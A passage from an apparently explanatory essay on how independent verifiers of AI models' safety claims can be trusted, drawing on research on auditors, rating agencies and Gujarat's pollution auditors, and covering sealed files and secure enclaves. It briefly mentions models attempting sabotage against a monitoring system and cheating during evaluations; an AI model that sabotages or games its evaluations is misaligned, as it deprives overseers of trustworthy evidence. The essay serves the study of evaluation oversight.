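A company with a warning was about eight times as likely to file as one without. Yet more than 98% of the companies with warnings did not file within the year, and auditors missed two out of every five that did. (A warning is not formally a prediction of failure, so the survivors were not all mistakes. Some may have found new lenders because the warning forced them to.)

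This table doesn't establish that auditors use their private knowledge well, because an outsider with only the accounts might do equally well. Using data from 1996 to 2015, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutiérrez Caro, 2020) found that going-concern opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, such as debt relative to assets.

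But the opinions and the ratios did not identify exactly the same companies, so combining them helped. When Gutiérrez Caro added the opinions to a model that already used ratios and market data, it correctly predicted 4.4% more defaults, apparently without more false alarms. The opinions also improved models that used credit ratings or published estimates of the chance of default.

An improvement of 4.4% is small for an expert who has spent months inside a company, but it measures only what the opinion adds when investors already know a lot from many other sources. It doesn't measure how much auditors know.

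The result may also overstate the auditor's foresight. Some lenders respond to a warning by refusing credit or demanding stricter terms, so the warning could help cause the default it seems to predict. Prediction studies can't easily separate this effect from the auditor's private knowledge. AI verifiers have less reason to worry about it, because announcing that a model is dangerous doesn't usually make it more dangerous, provided the announcement doesn't explain how to misuse it.

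### When regulators act on the opinion

A modified opinion can have serious consequences even if investors ignore it, because regulators may require an unmodified one. The SEC generally does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given an adverse opinion, or a qualified opinion because the accounts break accounting or disclosure rules. The company then can't meet its reporting duties until it corrects the accounts or otherwise resolves the auditor's objection.

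This is why recent American research is mostly about going-concern warnings, which the SEC does accept. Investors rarely see a listed company publish accounts that its auditor considers materially wrong. A serious disagreement is more likely to lead to a late filing or the auditor's resignation, as when EY resigned from Super Micro.

China's regulator allows companies to publish qualified accounts but considers the auditor's opinion in other decisions. According to Chen, Hu and colleagues, its officials treat a clean opinion with explanatory notes as not clean when they apply disclosure requirements and decide whether to delist a company. In the study's sample, 47 of the 48 companies delisted for poor performance had received a modified opinion in their final year.

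The same losses may have led to both the opinions and the removals, so their near-perfect match doesn't prove that the opinions caused the removals. Under rules in force for much of the period, a company that had lost money three years in a row faced removal anyway, and auditors often modify their opinions on such companies. A company with two years of losses already carried a "Special Treatment" mark to warn investors.

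Rules like the SEC's work partly by deterrence, because a company that knows it can't file qualified accounts has a strong reason to correct an error before the auditor signs. The correction protects investors better than a reservation they might not read. If the rule works perfectly, no modified opinions appear, and outsiders can't see how many errors it prevented.

The same rule also discourages auditors from expressing honest reservations, because an auditor with a moderate doubt must choose between a clean opinion and one that could shut the client out of the market. Some auditors will press for a correction, but others will persuade themselves that the doubt isn't material. Both responses produce a clean opinion, so readers can't tell from the public record which is more common.

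When a rule makes reservations almost impossible to publish, a clean opinion is less informative about a company than it appears, because companies that would have received any other opinion are missing from the comparison. The EU's platform audits have the opposite problem, since most services receive a negative overall opinion.

### Negotiation and changes of auditor

Earlier research summarised by Geiger and Kumas suggests that auditors and managers usually negotiate extensively before a company receives its first going-concern warning. Companies often dismiss the auditor after a warning they consider unwarranted.

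*Opinion shopping* means replacing an auditor, or threatening to, in order to get a better opinion. Dismissals alone do not show that it works. The new auditor may give the same warning, or may give a clean opinion because the company's finances have improved. To measure successful shopping, researchers have to estimate what opinion the old auditor would have given had it stayed.

A threat that works leaves even less evidence, because the auditor drops the warning and keeps the client. Studies that count dismissals therefore miss the cases in which pressure was most effective.

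Auditors have a strong reason not to give clean opinions too readily, because shareholders may sue if a company collapses soon after one. Geiger and Kumas cite evidence that auditors who had warned before a bankruptcy faced less risk from lawsuits. But an auditor that warns too often may lose clients. AI verifiers already feel that pressure, since there are few developers to work for. They feel hardly any pressure from lawsuits yet, and nobody has established who could sue a verifier over a wrong opinion on a model, or for what.

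Pressure can also change the type of opinion without removing the criticism. Earlier research cited by Chen, Hu and colleagues found that Chinese auditors often issued a clean opinion with explanatory notes where a qualified opinion would have been appropriate. The notes gave readers some information, but the company avoided the word "qualified". The regulator removed part of the incentive for this by treating both types of opinion alike.

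Chinese auditors sometimes resisted pressure, however. According to the same line of research, they were significantly more likely to modify their opinions on companies that had inflated their profits to meet a regulatory target. Because the target gave companies a reason to cheat, it was obvious where auditors should look.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Share prices will rarely show how readers react to an opinion on an AI model. Several leading developers have been private companies, and although Google and Meta are listed, the value of each depends on far more than one model's safety report. Anthropic's planned share sale may eventually let investors trade on METR's reviews, but other news would still make the price reaction hard to interpret. If Anthropic had been listed in November 2026, for example, investors would have had to weigh a worrying METR assessment of the company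 and a more reassuring one published on the same day.

The developer's share price would also reflect the expected effect on shareholders rather than the harm to the public. Shareholders lose money when a company goes bankrupt, so they have good reason to heed a bankruptcy warning. If a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the developer. The share price would fall only as far as investors expected lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. It might even rise if the warning revealed that the model was more capable than they had thought. A small market reaction would therefore be poor evidence that a safety warning was uninformative.

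The prediction studies are even harder to copy. Gutiérrez Caro could use 20 years of corporate defaults, which are fairly common and easy to identify. AI verifiers have published opinions for only a few years, and the catastrophes they assess have not happened. Their claims about smaller matters can be checked sooner. If a verifier doubts that a monitoring system catches most attempts at sabotage, tests may show within months whether it was right. Verifiers should keep a public list of such predictions and their results, so that researchers can study them without waiting for a disaster.

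Outsiders have less public data about AI models than about audited companies, so a verifier's opinion could easily add more than the 4.4% that auditors add. But readers also have less data to check the opinion against. An investor who doubts a going-concern warning can look up the company's debts, while a reader who doubts METR's view of Anthropic's withheld evidence has no public source to check.

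The Chinese finding that modified opinions change how investors read other figures probably applies better to AI evaluations. When METR criticised the answer options in Anthropic's employee survey, it gave readers a reason to be more careful with other conclusions based on similar surveys. A verifier can make this effect more useful by stating which of the developer's other claims share the same weakness.

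Readers can also learn from delay, as Chinese investors apparently did. If a developer has announced that a review is under way and it is months late, trouble is somewhat more likely. But verifiers are small organisations that miss deadlines for many ordinary reasons, so a delay is weak evidence unless the developer and verifier have published a date. This is another reason for the start notice in Ostrey's improved contract.

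Since prices can't put much pressure on developers, rules will probably have to. A government might forbid Larkfield to release a model without a clean opinion, much as the SEC refuses accounts with a qualified opinion. Larkfield would then correct a count of 20 successes to 28 before publication, which would be good. But it might also narrow its claim until nothing in it was doubtful, or look for a verifier with lower standards. A verifier with a small reservation would know that publishing it would stop the release, even if the model was well below the danger threshold.

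A better rule would depend on what the verifier found rather than on the name of the opinion. If the verifier counts 28 successes instead of 20, Larkfield should have to publish the right figure and explain the error. If it counts 56, which is above the threshold, Larkfield should have to hold the model back until its safeguards improve. If Larkfield withholds 150 logs, it should have to hand them over or repeat the runs. The regulator should also receive the verifier's first full draft along with the published opinion. Comparing the two would show whether Larkfield had fixed the problem or only persuaded the verifier to stop mentioning it.

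## Whether reputation can stand in for evidence nobody else sees

Most readers have only the published opinion and the verifier's name, unlike a regulator who has the verifier's first draft. They might still trust the opinion if the verifier would lose more by being caught in a falsehood than it could gain by signing one. Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, have long used this argument to defend their independence.

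### The auditor with many clients

In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo argued that larger audit firms could be expected to be more independent because they have more to lose if caught cheating. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains her reasoning. A client's first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn the business. Firms competing for the client bid less than that first audit will cost them and plan to recover the loss from later fees. The client can take away those later profits by changing auditors, which gives it some power over what the auditor writes. But an auditor with many clients expects similar profits from all of them, and could lose many of them if caught cheating for one. These profits therefore act as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

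A verifier that cares only about money will refuse to sign a false clean opinion if:

> gain from the false opinion < chance of exposure × future income lost

Suppose Ostrey expects to make $1 million in profit from each of its clients over the coming years. One of them, Larkfield, will leave unless Ostrey signs a false opinion, and all the others will leave if the falsehood comes out.

| Other clients | Chance of exposure | Timing | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
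|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Soon | $3 million | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | Soon | $0.4 million | No |
| 30 | 2% | Soon | $0.6 million | No |
| 30 | 10% | After ten years | $0.97 million | No, narrowly |

In the last row, Ostrey discounts future income by 12% a year, so a loss ten years away counts for about a third of its size.

Clients rarely provide equal income, so each client's share matters more than the number of clients. If a client supplies 10% of the verifier's expected profits, honesty is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above about 11%. At 15%, the chance must be above about 18%. If a client supplies half, the loss from even certain exposure would only equal the gain from a false opinion. The limits of 10% or 15% of annual fees used in other fields are therefore reassuring only if false opinions are exposed fairly often.

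Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that audits get cheaper as the auditor learns. The inequality doesn't need this, because it only requires that clients be profitable. Their more serious doubt is about DeAngelo's definition of audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it, since fear of losing clients mainly affects reporting. Ostrey could have every reason to be honest and still not notice that Larkfield had supplied a weakened copy of its model.

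The people who sign may also have less to lose than their firm does, since one office can depend heavily on one client. Yet Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite research showing that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the office. One likely reason is that a large client's collapse attracts more attention and lawsuits, which raises both the auditor's chance of exposure and the resulting loss.

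### Bribes, prices and rivals

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when a certifier can resist a bribe. In his economic model, a new seller arrives each period with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers can't see the quality, so without certification they pay 0.5, the average quality.

A certifier then offers to measure and announce the quality for a price *p*. Sellers with quality above 2*p* pay for this and the rest don't. The uncertified products have an average quality of *p*, so they sell for *p*. A seller with a worthless product would therefore get *p* without a certificate but 1 with a false top mark, and would pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and never again trust a certifier that lied. Honesty survives if:

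> λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of the largest bribe to the certifier, where λ is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours, such as extra consulting work. The right side is the value of all future honest business. There, 1 − 2*p* is the share of sellers who pay, *c* is the cost of a test, and δ is what a dollar earned next period is worth today. This is DeAngelo's inequality when exposure is certain.

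With cash bribes and costless tests, the certifier earns most at a price of 0.25. This table gives the least that next period's dollar must be worth today for the certifier to stay honest. The last two rows extend Strausz's formula to cases he didn't calculate:

| Situation | Required value today of next period's dollar |
|---|---|
| Price of 0.25, no rival, certain exposure | 86 cents |
| The price falls to 0.10 | 92 cents |
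| A rival takes half the future work | 92 cents |
| Buyers catch only one lie in ten | 98 cents |

Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high prices and tends towards monopoly, because a certifier with more future work has more to protect. He also finds that the price of certification may have to be higher than a monopolist would choose. A higher price makes uncertified products sell for more, so bad sellers gain less from a bribe. In this example, though, that effect is worth less than half a cent.

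The chance of exposure matters much more. Buyers of a faulty appliance soon find out, but many readers of AI opinions never will.

### Honest opinions that reveal very little

A verifier can also be completely honest yet tell readers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that chooses how much of its findings to publish. The certifier often profits most by revealing only whether quality passes a minimal standard. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on rating agencies, describes the extreme result, in which every seller pays for the same uninformative rating because buyers would assume the worst about any seller without one.

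Product labels are a milder case. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label in the United States, which shows only that an appliance uses little energy, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the exact amount. Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies products as pass or fail, typically keeps the test results confidential.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) that vague certificates reduce the threat of bribery, since a seller has less reason to pay for a better mark if the mark reveals little. They warn that banning them could destroy some markets in which certifiers have little reputation to protect.

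This is a real argument against detailed grades for AI models, but probably not a decisive one, because vague opinions tell readers of AI safety reports much less. If verifiers write "we agree that the risk is low" about every leading developer, readers learn little more than that each developer gave a verifier access. METR's separate grades for each claim avoid much of this problem.

### How a good record can be spent

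*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows why a long run of sound opinions may not be enough reason to trust a verifier. In the paper's model, as Jeon and Lovo describe it, investors can't tell whether a rating agency is committed to the truth or is honest only when honesty is profitable. The agency earns nothing from a project with a low rating, because the project doesn't go ahead. The fee for a high rating rises with the agency's reputation.

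A rating agency that cares only about profit may begin by rating accurately, because this raises its future fees. Once its reputation is good enough, a false high rating earns enough to make cheating worthwhile. Mathis and colleagues conclude that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

As evidence, Jeon and Lovo report that the three main agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to a growing share of American subprime mortgage securities over eight years. This could have been an honest mistake. Fitch's model, for example, assumed in 2007 that house prices would keep rising. But Jeon and Lovo also cite a study by Griffin and Tang whose finding is harder to explain as a mistake. Within the same agency, the division that issued ratings used more generous assumptions than the division that monitored them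 afterwards, which had less reason to please clients.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, find that agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom, when fees are high, few borrowers default, and agencies compete with other employers for analysts. AI verifiers now work in a similar boom, and some of their staff could earn more at the companies they review. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

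### Pressure to say what people expect

Concern for reputation can distort an opinion even if the verifier never lies for money. Jeon and Lovo describe work by Mariano on a rating agency that wants to look accurate but isn't sure of its own evidence. If nearly everyone expects a project to succeed, the agency may ignore a private warning sign and predict success too.

Suppose Ostrey sees evidence that raises its estimate of the chance that Larkfield's model will cause a serious incident from 1% to 10%. If Ostrey calls the model safe, it will probably still turn out to be right, but an insurer would very much want to know about the increase. Ostrey could avoid this problem by publishing a probability, or a grade such as "uncertain", rather than only a verdict.

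Jeon and Lovo argue that an agency that must prove itself quickly can't credibly promise to report bad news, because a bad rating stops the project and nobody then learns whether the rating was right. A new verifier also has this difficulty. If Ostrey persuades Larkfield not to release a dangerous model, there will be no incident to prove Ostrey right.

Developers see a verifier's drafts and private messages, while the public sees only the final text. Frenkel, another researcher in the survey, shows how a rating agency can build a private reputation for leniency among its clients without damaging its public one. There is some evidence of this in banking, where agencies gave more favourable ratings to large banks and to banks likely to bring them more business. A developer choosing an AI verifier might value a private reputation for leniency too.

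### Asking several verifiers and publishing one opinion

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, study companies that shop for ratings. An agency proposes a rating, and the company pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take published ratings at face value.

If each agency wrongly approves bad products 20% of the time, a company with a bad product that can ask two agencies has a 36% chance of at least one approval, provided the agencies' errors are independent. Both agencies may be honest, but readers see only the approval. Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies can therefore serve investors worse than a monopoly. They also expect agencies to inflate ratings more for their most important clients.

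Ratings shopping works best when the product is hard to judge. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that honest agencies give similar ratings to simple assets but may disagree about complex ones, which gives the seller different ratings to choose from. AI models are hard to judge. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that two honest verifiers could have published very different figures.

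The evidence on competition is mixed. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became less informative as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. But when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, which only one agency had covered before, it applied stricter standards than that agency.

In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. This is compatible with Strausz's result, because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers follow the disclosure rules they announce, while Strausz allows them to take bribes. Competition can make honest verifiers publish more, but it can also leave each verifier with less future income to lose by taking a bribe.

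Bolton and colleagues recommend that clients pay before they learn the result, and that agencies publish every rating a client asks for. They admit that paying in advance may weaken the agency's reason to work carefully, so someone may also need to oversee its methods. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic that reputation can keep ratings sound. But even in their account, ratings remain distorted because buyers don't have to reveal the ones they receive. The start notice in Ostrey's improved contract would at least show readers that an opinion was missing.

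### What scandals cost audit firms

All these arguments depend on exposure being damaging. In January 2002, Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron, admitted that it had destroyed a significant number of documents. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days. Shares of clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell further.

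Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) challenged the idea that Andersen's lost reputation caused the fall in its clients' share prices, arguing that other news could have affected the same companies. This objection is especially strong for the Houston clients, because Houston is a centre of the energy industry and bad news about energy could easily look like a loss of faith in the auditor.

Investors may also have worried that Andersen could no longer pay damages if they sued. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of audits of securities brokers, lists both lawsuits and reputation as reasons for auditors to do good work. Countries where shareholders rarely win lawsuits against auditors offer a better test of reputation alone.

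In Germany, where the law gave auditors a lot of protection, KPMG had audited ComROAD, a technology company that turned out to have invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that KPMG's other clients lost about 3% of their value around events in the scandal, and that more clients than usual left KPMG that year. In Japan, regulators suspended the audit firm ChuoAoyama for two months in 2006 over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of its clients left. Some may have left only because they needed an auditor that was allowed to work, but the two cases together are fairly good evidence that an auditor loses business when its reputation is damaged.

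These studies are weaker evidence that fear of this loss keeps auditors honest. They start with frauds that have already come to light, so they measure the loss that follows exposure but not how likely exposure is.

Rating agencies suffered much less. Jeon and Lovo note that the main agencies remained very powerful after the 2008 financial crisis ruined their reputations. American regulators had recognised seven more agencies between 2003 and 2008, but the newcomers won little business. One explanation is that financial rules required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers still needed ratings from recognised agencies whether or not anybody believed them.

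The same could happen in AI if laws make developers buy an audit from one of a few approved firms. An auditor would then still have customers after a scandal, unless the authorities could remove it from the list.

### Who pays AI verifiers and who lets them in

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.

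Refusing payment removes the most obvious gain from a false opinion. But it also removes the fee income a verifier would lose if the false opinion were exposed, so DeAngelo's argument no longer works in its original form. METR still needs the developers' cooperation, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as it could withdraw fees.

In October 2026, METR's site listed 22 risk assessments going back to 2023. METR did three of them, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. The other 19 were all partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI or both, with Anthropic taking part in 10 and OpenAI in 12. If access were counted as income, each company's share would be far above the 10% or 15% of income from one client that worries regulators elsewhere.

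Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer can use this influence without threatening anyone, for example by offering less time or fewer interviews for the next review.

Developers also depend on verifiers, because they need respected ones and there are few. METR can still test public models without permission, and it doesn't need access to make a profit. It would also be awkward for Anthropic to remove METR staff after a critical report, having announced that they would work in its offices. A verifier is best protected against removal when the engagement is public and it can explain why it left.

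A bigger problem is that a wrong opinion may never be exposed. Suppose a verifier reports that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, when the true chance is one in 20. There is a 95% chance that no catastrophe will happen that year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Even after a catastrophe, the verifier could say that an unlikely event had occurred.

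Errors are easier to find in narrower claims. Another laboratory could repeat Larkfield's 400 runs, or a former employee could reveal that the company had discarded some of them.

Confidentiality makes a verifier's mistakes harder to catch. After Anthropic made cuts to METR's November 2026 assessment, outside experts had little chance of noticing a mistake in it. Reputation is therefore least reliable as a safeguard when the evidence is confidential, which is also when readers most need a safeguard.

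### Non-profit and government verifiers

Some verifiers have reasons for honesty that don't depend on fees. A non-profit needs donors, staff and a good name among other researchers. Its staff may also care about preventing a disaster, which changes the inequality:

> gain from the false opinion < chance of exposure × loss if exposed + harm the verifier would regret

The new term matters even if nobody ever discovers the lie, which is probably the best reason to trust a mission-driven verifier with secret evidence. But outsiders have to infer motives from behaviour, such as refusing payment or publishing findings that annoy the company. METR did both when it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

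Good motives can also bias a verifier. Its staff might soften a criticism because they believe keeping their access to the company will prevent more harm than one blunt report. Or a group founded to reduce AI risk might see danger in ambiguous evidence, particularly if its donors expect it to. Readers should therefore know who funds a non-profit verifier and whether those donors own shares in AI companies, even if the developer under review pays it nothing.

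Taxpayers fund a government verifier, so losing one developer's goodwill need not threaten its survival. It may still need developers to grant access voluntarily, and ministers may want to attract AI companies or avoid embarrassing a national champion. Jeon and Lovo discuss a public body for rating debt. They see advantages in letting regulators choose the rating criteria, but are unsure whether these would justify the effort of building the body's credibility, and they think its incentives would need careful design.

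They also discuss having a board assign rating agencies to issuers, an idea in the US financial reforms of 2010. The issuer would still pay, but an agency would no longer win its first job on a product by promising to be lenient. The issuer could still shop for additional ratings. An AI version would work only if the board also secured access for the verifier, because a developer could otherwise deny access to an assigned verifier it disliked.

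### When reputation deserves weight

Several conditions have to hold together, since a large loss means little if exposure is almost impossible:

| Condition | AI verifiers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The verifier's pay doesn't depend on its conclusion | Holds for METR's risk assessments and for SecureBio |
| No single developer can deprive it of much of its work | Fails for METR's non-public work, and probably for most others |
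| Outsiders would probably find a false opinion, and soon | Sometimes holds for narrow claims, rarely for claims about catastrophe |
| Exposure would cost it access, funding or staff | Plausible but untested, and a shortage of verifiers could protect a bad one |
| The public learns about unfavourable and abandoned reviews | Holds in part, where contracts protect publication |

Reputation can therefore add some confidence to an opinion such as "the model succeeded in 20 of 400 runs", provided someone else could repeat the test. It adds much less to "the risk of catastrophe is very low". For that claim, METR's refusal of payment and its willingness to publish unwelcome findings are better reasons for trust than its fear of exposure. Both suggest that METR means what it writes, but neither shows that its judgement is right.

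## Letting someone else check the hidden evidence

An insurer that can't read Larkfield's logs might still accept Ostrey's opinion if someone the insurer trusts can read them. Ostrey would also have more reason to be careful and honest, provided it knows before signing that a check may follow. There are several ways to arrange this:

| Arrangement | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
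| Full report to a regulator | Whether the public version is fair | Specialist staff, and one more place for a leak |
| Second verifier | Whether another expert reaches the same conclusion | Close to the price of a second engagement |
| Inspection by an oversight body | Whether the verifier did the work it claims, in a sample of cases | A new institution with legal powers |
| Later release | Whether the opinion convinces everyone who reads the evidence | A long wait |
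| Published fingerprint of the sealed file | That nobody has altered the file | Almost nothing |

### Sending the full report to a regulator

A regulator with the full report can compare it with the public version and, if it has the power, order corrections. But every new reader makes a leak more likely. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, base their safeguards on principles such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. Officials could read the most sensitive items on the developer's premises without taking copies.

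Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted audit reports to a company's board and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. This seems too cautious for the leading developers. Executives and directors are responsible for the company's success, so knowing that they have read the report does little to reassure an outsider.

Still, sending a report to a regulator achieves little if the regulator doesn't use it. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate for enforcement, so its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

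### The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with this regulator to test a different auditing system. The old system had strict rules on paper. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

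The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
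- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but when the colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. The auditors had placed most of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

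| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

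Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because the dirtiest plants had improved. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Under the new system, plants could no longer dismiss an auditor or vary its pay, which removed most of the gain from a false report, and repeat visits made exposure more likely. Without the other changes, a 20% chance of a recheck might not have been enough to deter false reports. If Ostrey would gain $1 million from a false opinion and lose $4 million if caught, a 20% chance of exposure costs it only $0.8 million on average.

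Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, though there are some hints. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system just when accuracy pay began. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise visit to one of their clients there, which suggests that rechecks mattered even without the other reforms.

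The result probably carries over best to narrow claims about AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney again, and in the study the median repeat visit came 10 days after the auditor's. But nobody can remeasure a broad claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low". The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters, and about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. Without penalties, accurate reports would have given the plants much less reason to clean up.

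### A second verifier

The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat were not allowed to audit these plants, so they could not earn future audit fees by pleasing their operators. A second AI verifier should be similarly independent. A university laboratory or a government institute would often be better than a commercial rival, which might want to embarrass the first verifier or impress the developer. The regulator or the insurer should choose the second verifier, since Larkfield could otherwise pick whoever was most likely to agree.

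The second verifier could reread the evidence or repeat the tests. Rereading takes less work and can catch bad reasoning, but it can't show that the evidence was false from the start. Repeating the tests can, but only if the second verifier gets the model from someone other than Larkfield. If Larkfield gave both verifiers the same weakened copy, they would reach the same wrong answer even if both were honest.

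A second reading would be most useful where experts could reasonably disagree about the hidden evidence, as with METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Another team could read that evidence and publish a single sentence, such as "We read the full evidence and would put the speed-up lower", without revealing Anthropic's methods.

An outside check can take a lot of work. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' data privately in its data centres. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the public summary. A second verifier could save time by starting from the first one's file, but might then miss the same things.

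### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States placed the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Its inspectors can read an audit's working papers, which investors never see.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether this made investors trust companies' earnings more. They measured how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news, because a stronger reaction to the same news suggests greater trust. When a company announces profits 10% higher than expected, for example, its shares might rise 5% if investors believe the figure, but only 3% if they suspect exaggeration.

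The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on when a company's financial year ended, which firm audited it and when inspectors visited that firm. Gipper and colleagues could compare companies already under the regime with those that weren't yet. This makes it less likely that a general recovery of confidence after Enron explains the result.

Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight began. Trading volume also responded more when companies filed their annual reports. So readers seem to give more weight to work they can't see if they know someone inspects it.

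However, the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been too trusting. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that outside checks make auditors more honest, because the researchers compared a sample of the auditors' readings with second measurements. Neither study tested inspection without consequences. The PCAOB could fine auditors or bar them from the market, and the Gujarat auditors knew the regulator could strike them off.

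### Later release and sealed files

Some evidence can eventually be published. Ostrey and Larkfield could agree to publish the description of a monitoring gap once Larkfield has closed it, or a training method after two years. Delayed publication can still deter a false opinion, because at a discount rate of 12% a year, a loss two years away counts for about 80% of its full size. But it is little help to the insurer that needs an answer now, and a weapons recipe may never be safe to publish.

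The delay also gives people time to alter the file. A cryptographic *fingerprint*, or hash, makes any change detectable. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the program is sound, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or make a different file with the same string.

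Ostrey could publish the fingerprint of its full file with the opinion on 5 October 2026. When a regulator opened the file in 2028, it would run the same program and compare the two strings. A match would show that the file already existed when Ostrey published the fingerprint and that nobody had changed it since. It would not show that the file was true or complete:

| What happened | Does the fingerprint match in 2028? |
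|---|---|
| Ostrey sealed all 400 genuine logs | Yes |
| Larkfield ran the test 600 times and supplied the best 400 logs | Yes |
| Larkfield supplied a weakened copy of the model | Yes |
| Ostrey invented its repeat runs before sealing the file | Yes |
| Ostrey changed "28 successes" to "20" after sealing the file | No |

A fingerprint can also reveal a secret if the file's contents are easy to guess. If the sealed file contained only the sentence "The model succeeded in 20 of 400 runs", a stranger could calculate the fingerprint of the sentence for each of the 401 possible counts and see which one matched. Ostrey can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before sealing it.

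A dishonest verifier could fingerprint several versions of a file and later reveal the most convenient one. Verifiers should therefore publish exactly one fingerprint with each opinion. Someone else should also hold an encrypted copy of the file, because a fingerprint can't restore anything the verifier has deleted.

Fingerprints are much more useful when combined with random checks. Ostrey could seal each log separately and let a regulator choose which ones to open after the opinion is published. Suppose 20 of the 380 logs reported as failures were really successes. If the regulator opened 60 of the 380 at random, it would have only about a 3% chance of missing all 20. Neither Larkfield nor Ostrey could replace the bad logs after learning which logs the regulator had chosen.

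### Running the test inside protected hardware

With *confidential computing*, the two sides can run a secret test on a secret model without showing either to the other. The test runs in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. As Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains, the hardware can also produce a fingerprint of the exact software running inside. (Engineers call this process "attestation", but it involves no auditor and no opinion.)

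Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works for an AI evaluation:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each layer of its software, and the chip's secure hardware signs the results.
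3. The developer and the evaluator each compare these fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. Most of its source code is public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm what a fingerprint stands for.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

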